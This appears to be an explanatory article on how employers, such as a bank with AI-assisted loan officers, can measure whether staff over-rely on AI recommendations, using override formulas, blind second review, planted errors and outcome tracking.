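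A firm doesn't need employees' first answers to find this out. Schoeffer and colleagues show that three percentages are enough for yes-or-no decisions. If *f* is the accuracy of the final decisions, the share of all decisions in which someone correctly overrode the AI is:

(*o* + *f* − *a*) / 2

Team A corrected an AI error in (10% + 86% − 80%) / 2 = 8% of its 200 decisions. That is 16 of the AI's 40 errors, and the team followed the other 24.

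However, the comparison of over-reliance depends on only 40 wrong recommendations per team, so a gap of 20 percentage points could just about be due to chance. If the AI were right 99% of the time, 200 applications would include only two wrong recommendations, and the bank would need thousands of decisions to compare the teams.

### Where the research measures disagree

In their April 2026 review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found that researchers most often reported the accuracy of final decisions (16 experiments), followed by over-reliance (13), relative AI reliance (10) and relative self-reliance (9). Researchers reported agreement, switching and under-reliance in eight experiments each. If a study measures over-reliance but not under-reliance, a remedy that only makes people reject more advice can look better than it is, because the study doesn't count the good advice they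 reject.

Researchers also calculate over-reliance in different ways. Team A followed 24 of 40 wrong recommendations, or 60%. In ten of those 24 cases, the officers had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues' method leaves such cases out of both counts, which would reduce Team A's over-reliance to 14 of 30, or 47%. Two experiments in the review separate cases where someone abandons a right answer after seeing the AI's advice from cases where the advice confirms a wrong one, and treat both as harmful.

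The formula printed in the review divides the 14 right answers that Team A abandoned by all 70 disagreements, which gives yet another figure for over-reliance, 20%. With this formula, if the officers' first answers had been wrong more often in cases where the AI was right, there would have been more disagreements and the over-reliance figure would have been lower, even if the officers treated wrong advice exactly as before. The review also prints the formula for weight of advice upside down, so people who moved less towards the advice would score higher. A company that buys a measure of over-reliance should ask the supplier for the exact formula.

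A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at correcting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations seem to have made people follow the AI slightly more whether it was right or wrong, which is enough to raise a combined score when most of the advice is right.

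Separate scores can also mislead people who read only one of them. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 participants to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the 16 reviews. When the AI gave no explanations, participants kept 71.9% of the right answers it contradicted, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

The other score suggests instead that participants could hardly tell when the AI was right and were reluctant to change their minds. They switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, the figures were 38.9% and 30.6%, so the highlighting may have helped them a little.

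None of these experiments provides a normal rate of over-reliance that a bank could compare itself with. Twenty of the 22 in the review tested people with no particular expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI.

### Tracking outcomes

To measure over-reliance at work, an employer has to find out which recommendations were wrong. The most direct way is to wait for the outcome. Researchers have done this with employers' records, for example by checking whether Alibaba's customers came back with the same problem within three days, or how long workers stayed after managers hired them against a test's recommendation.

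Three days is unusually quick. A loan may take years to fail, and by then the bank may have replaced both the AI and the officer. To learn about the firms it turns away, the bank could approve a few refused applications at random, but that is expensive. If a bad loan costs $50,000, a good one earns $5,000 and the AI's refusals are right 95% of the time, approving 20 refused applications would cost about $945,000. A bank might reasonably try this only with very small loans.

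A bad outcome also doesn't prove that the officer could have done better, so someone has to reread the files for warning signs. A reader who knows that a firm failed will easily find some. The bank can reduce this hindsight bias by mixing in loans that went well and hiding the outcomes from the reader.

### Blind second review

A second officer can assess a sample of applications without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision. This takes days rather than years and covers refusals as well as approvals. The sample should include decisions where the first officer followed the AI, since over-reliance occurs in those decisions.

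The second officer will also make mistakes, and if the AI is accurate, her mistakes can outnumber the AI errors she catches. Suppose the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 applications, the second officer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. She will disagree with the AI on 140 applications, but on 95 of these, about two-thirds, the apparent AI error will be her own.

Having three officers review each file and taking the majority view would help. If their errors were also unrelated, the majority would be right about 97% of the time and would disagree with the AI on about 75 applications. The AI would still be right on about 27 of these. In practice, colleagues with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The bank would do better to investigate the disagreements than to count them as errors.

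A blind review also has to hide any summary the AI wrote, as well as its recommendation. A second officer who reads the summary may miss whatever the AI missed.

### Planted errors

An employer can plant wrong recommendations itself, so that it knows in advance which ones employees should reject. Airport security software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether screeners spot them. That tests how well screeners search, not how much they rely on an AI's advice, but a bank could adapt the method by adding old loan applications with known outcomes to a loan officer's queue, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones. It would need both kinds because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

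The ICO lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option for organisations to consider. These exercises give reviewers deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether they disagree with the AI. The listing doesn't show that any organisation uses them. Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend planted errors, but for controlled studies.

Planting errors gives results sooner than waiting for real ones, but a small sample still leaves the catch rate uncertain. If an officer catches ten of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which is far too wide a range to use in her annual appraisal. If ten officers together catch 100 of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%, which is enough to show the bank that its review process misses many errors.

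The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. If they are too obvious, the bank will overestimate how careful its officers are. Planting many errors may also change how officers work. An AI that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors in 1,000 recommendations, so planting 20 more triples the number officers see. They may then check more carefully than usual, as recruiters did in Dell'Acqua's study when their AI was less accurate, or start rejecting good advice. An organisation must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted recommendation, which is easy with an old loan file but much harder with a live medical case.

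### When there is no right answer

All of these methods work best when people accept or reject a clear recommendation. A marketing manager who spends an hour developing a campaign with a chatbot doesn't make that kind of choice. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that she may take one idea and reject another, and that the chatbot may influence how she thinks about the problem before she has her own answer. They suggest comparing drafts with the final text to see how much of the AI's work remains, and recording whether people open its sources.

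How much of an AI draft people keep and whether they open its sources are useful signs of how they work, but neither measures over-reliance. A manager may keep every word of a draft because she read it carefully and liked it. She may also open a source without reading it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by whether people achieve what they wanted. Someone who relied on AI and failed would have over-relied. This at least gives a company something to measure, but it would also count relying on AI for a good campaign as over-reliance if the campaign failed because a rival cut its prices.

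A company can measure how strongly an AI influences a choice even when both options are good. It could have the AI recommend campaign A to half of its managers, chosen at random, and campaign B to the rest. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second choose campaign A, the recommendation changed the choice of about 30% of managers. The company must then judge whether that is too much, based on how independently it wants its managers to think.

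### How monitoring changes behaviour

Employees may change their behaviour when they know that someone is measuring it. In Almog's study, freelancers relied less on an AI, and became less accurate, when an evaluator could see how often they followed it. A loan officer who knows that the bank flags low override rates can avoid being flagged, without getting any better at catching errors, by overriding a few recommendations on loans too small to matter.

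The bank can reduce this problem by publishing results for teams rather than individuals, and by using them to decide which loans need a second review. But if it hides the monitoring completely, officers who discover a planted error may feel tricked. Telling them that some files are tests, without saying which, is fairer and probably keeps most of the monitoring's value.

An organisation can put a human in the loop without checking how well the arrangement works. In a draft impact assessment for its new guidance on automated decisions, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator's advice on human review covers testing samples of decisions, reporting the results to senior managers and giving reviewers a manageable caseload. A bank that did all three would learn much more about its officers' reliance on AI than it would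 from a usage dashboard.
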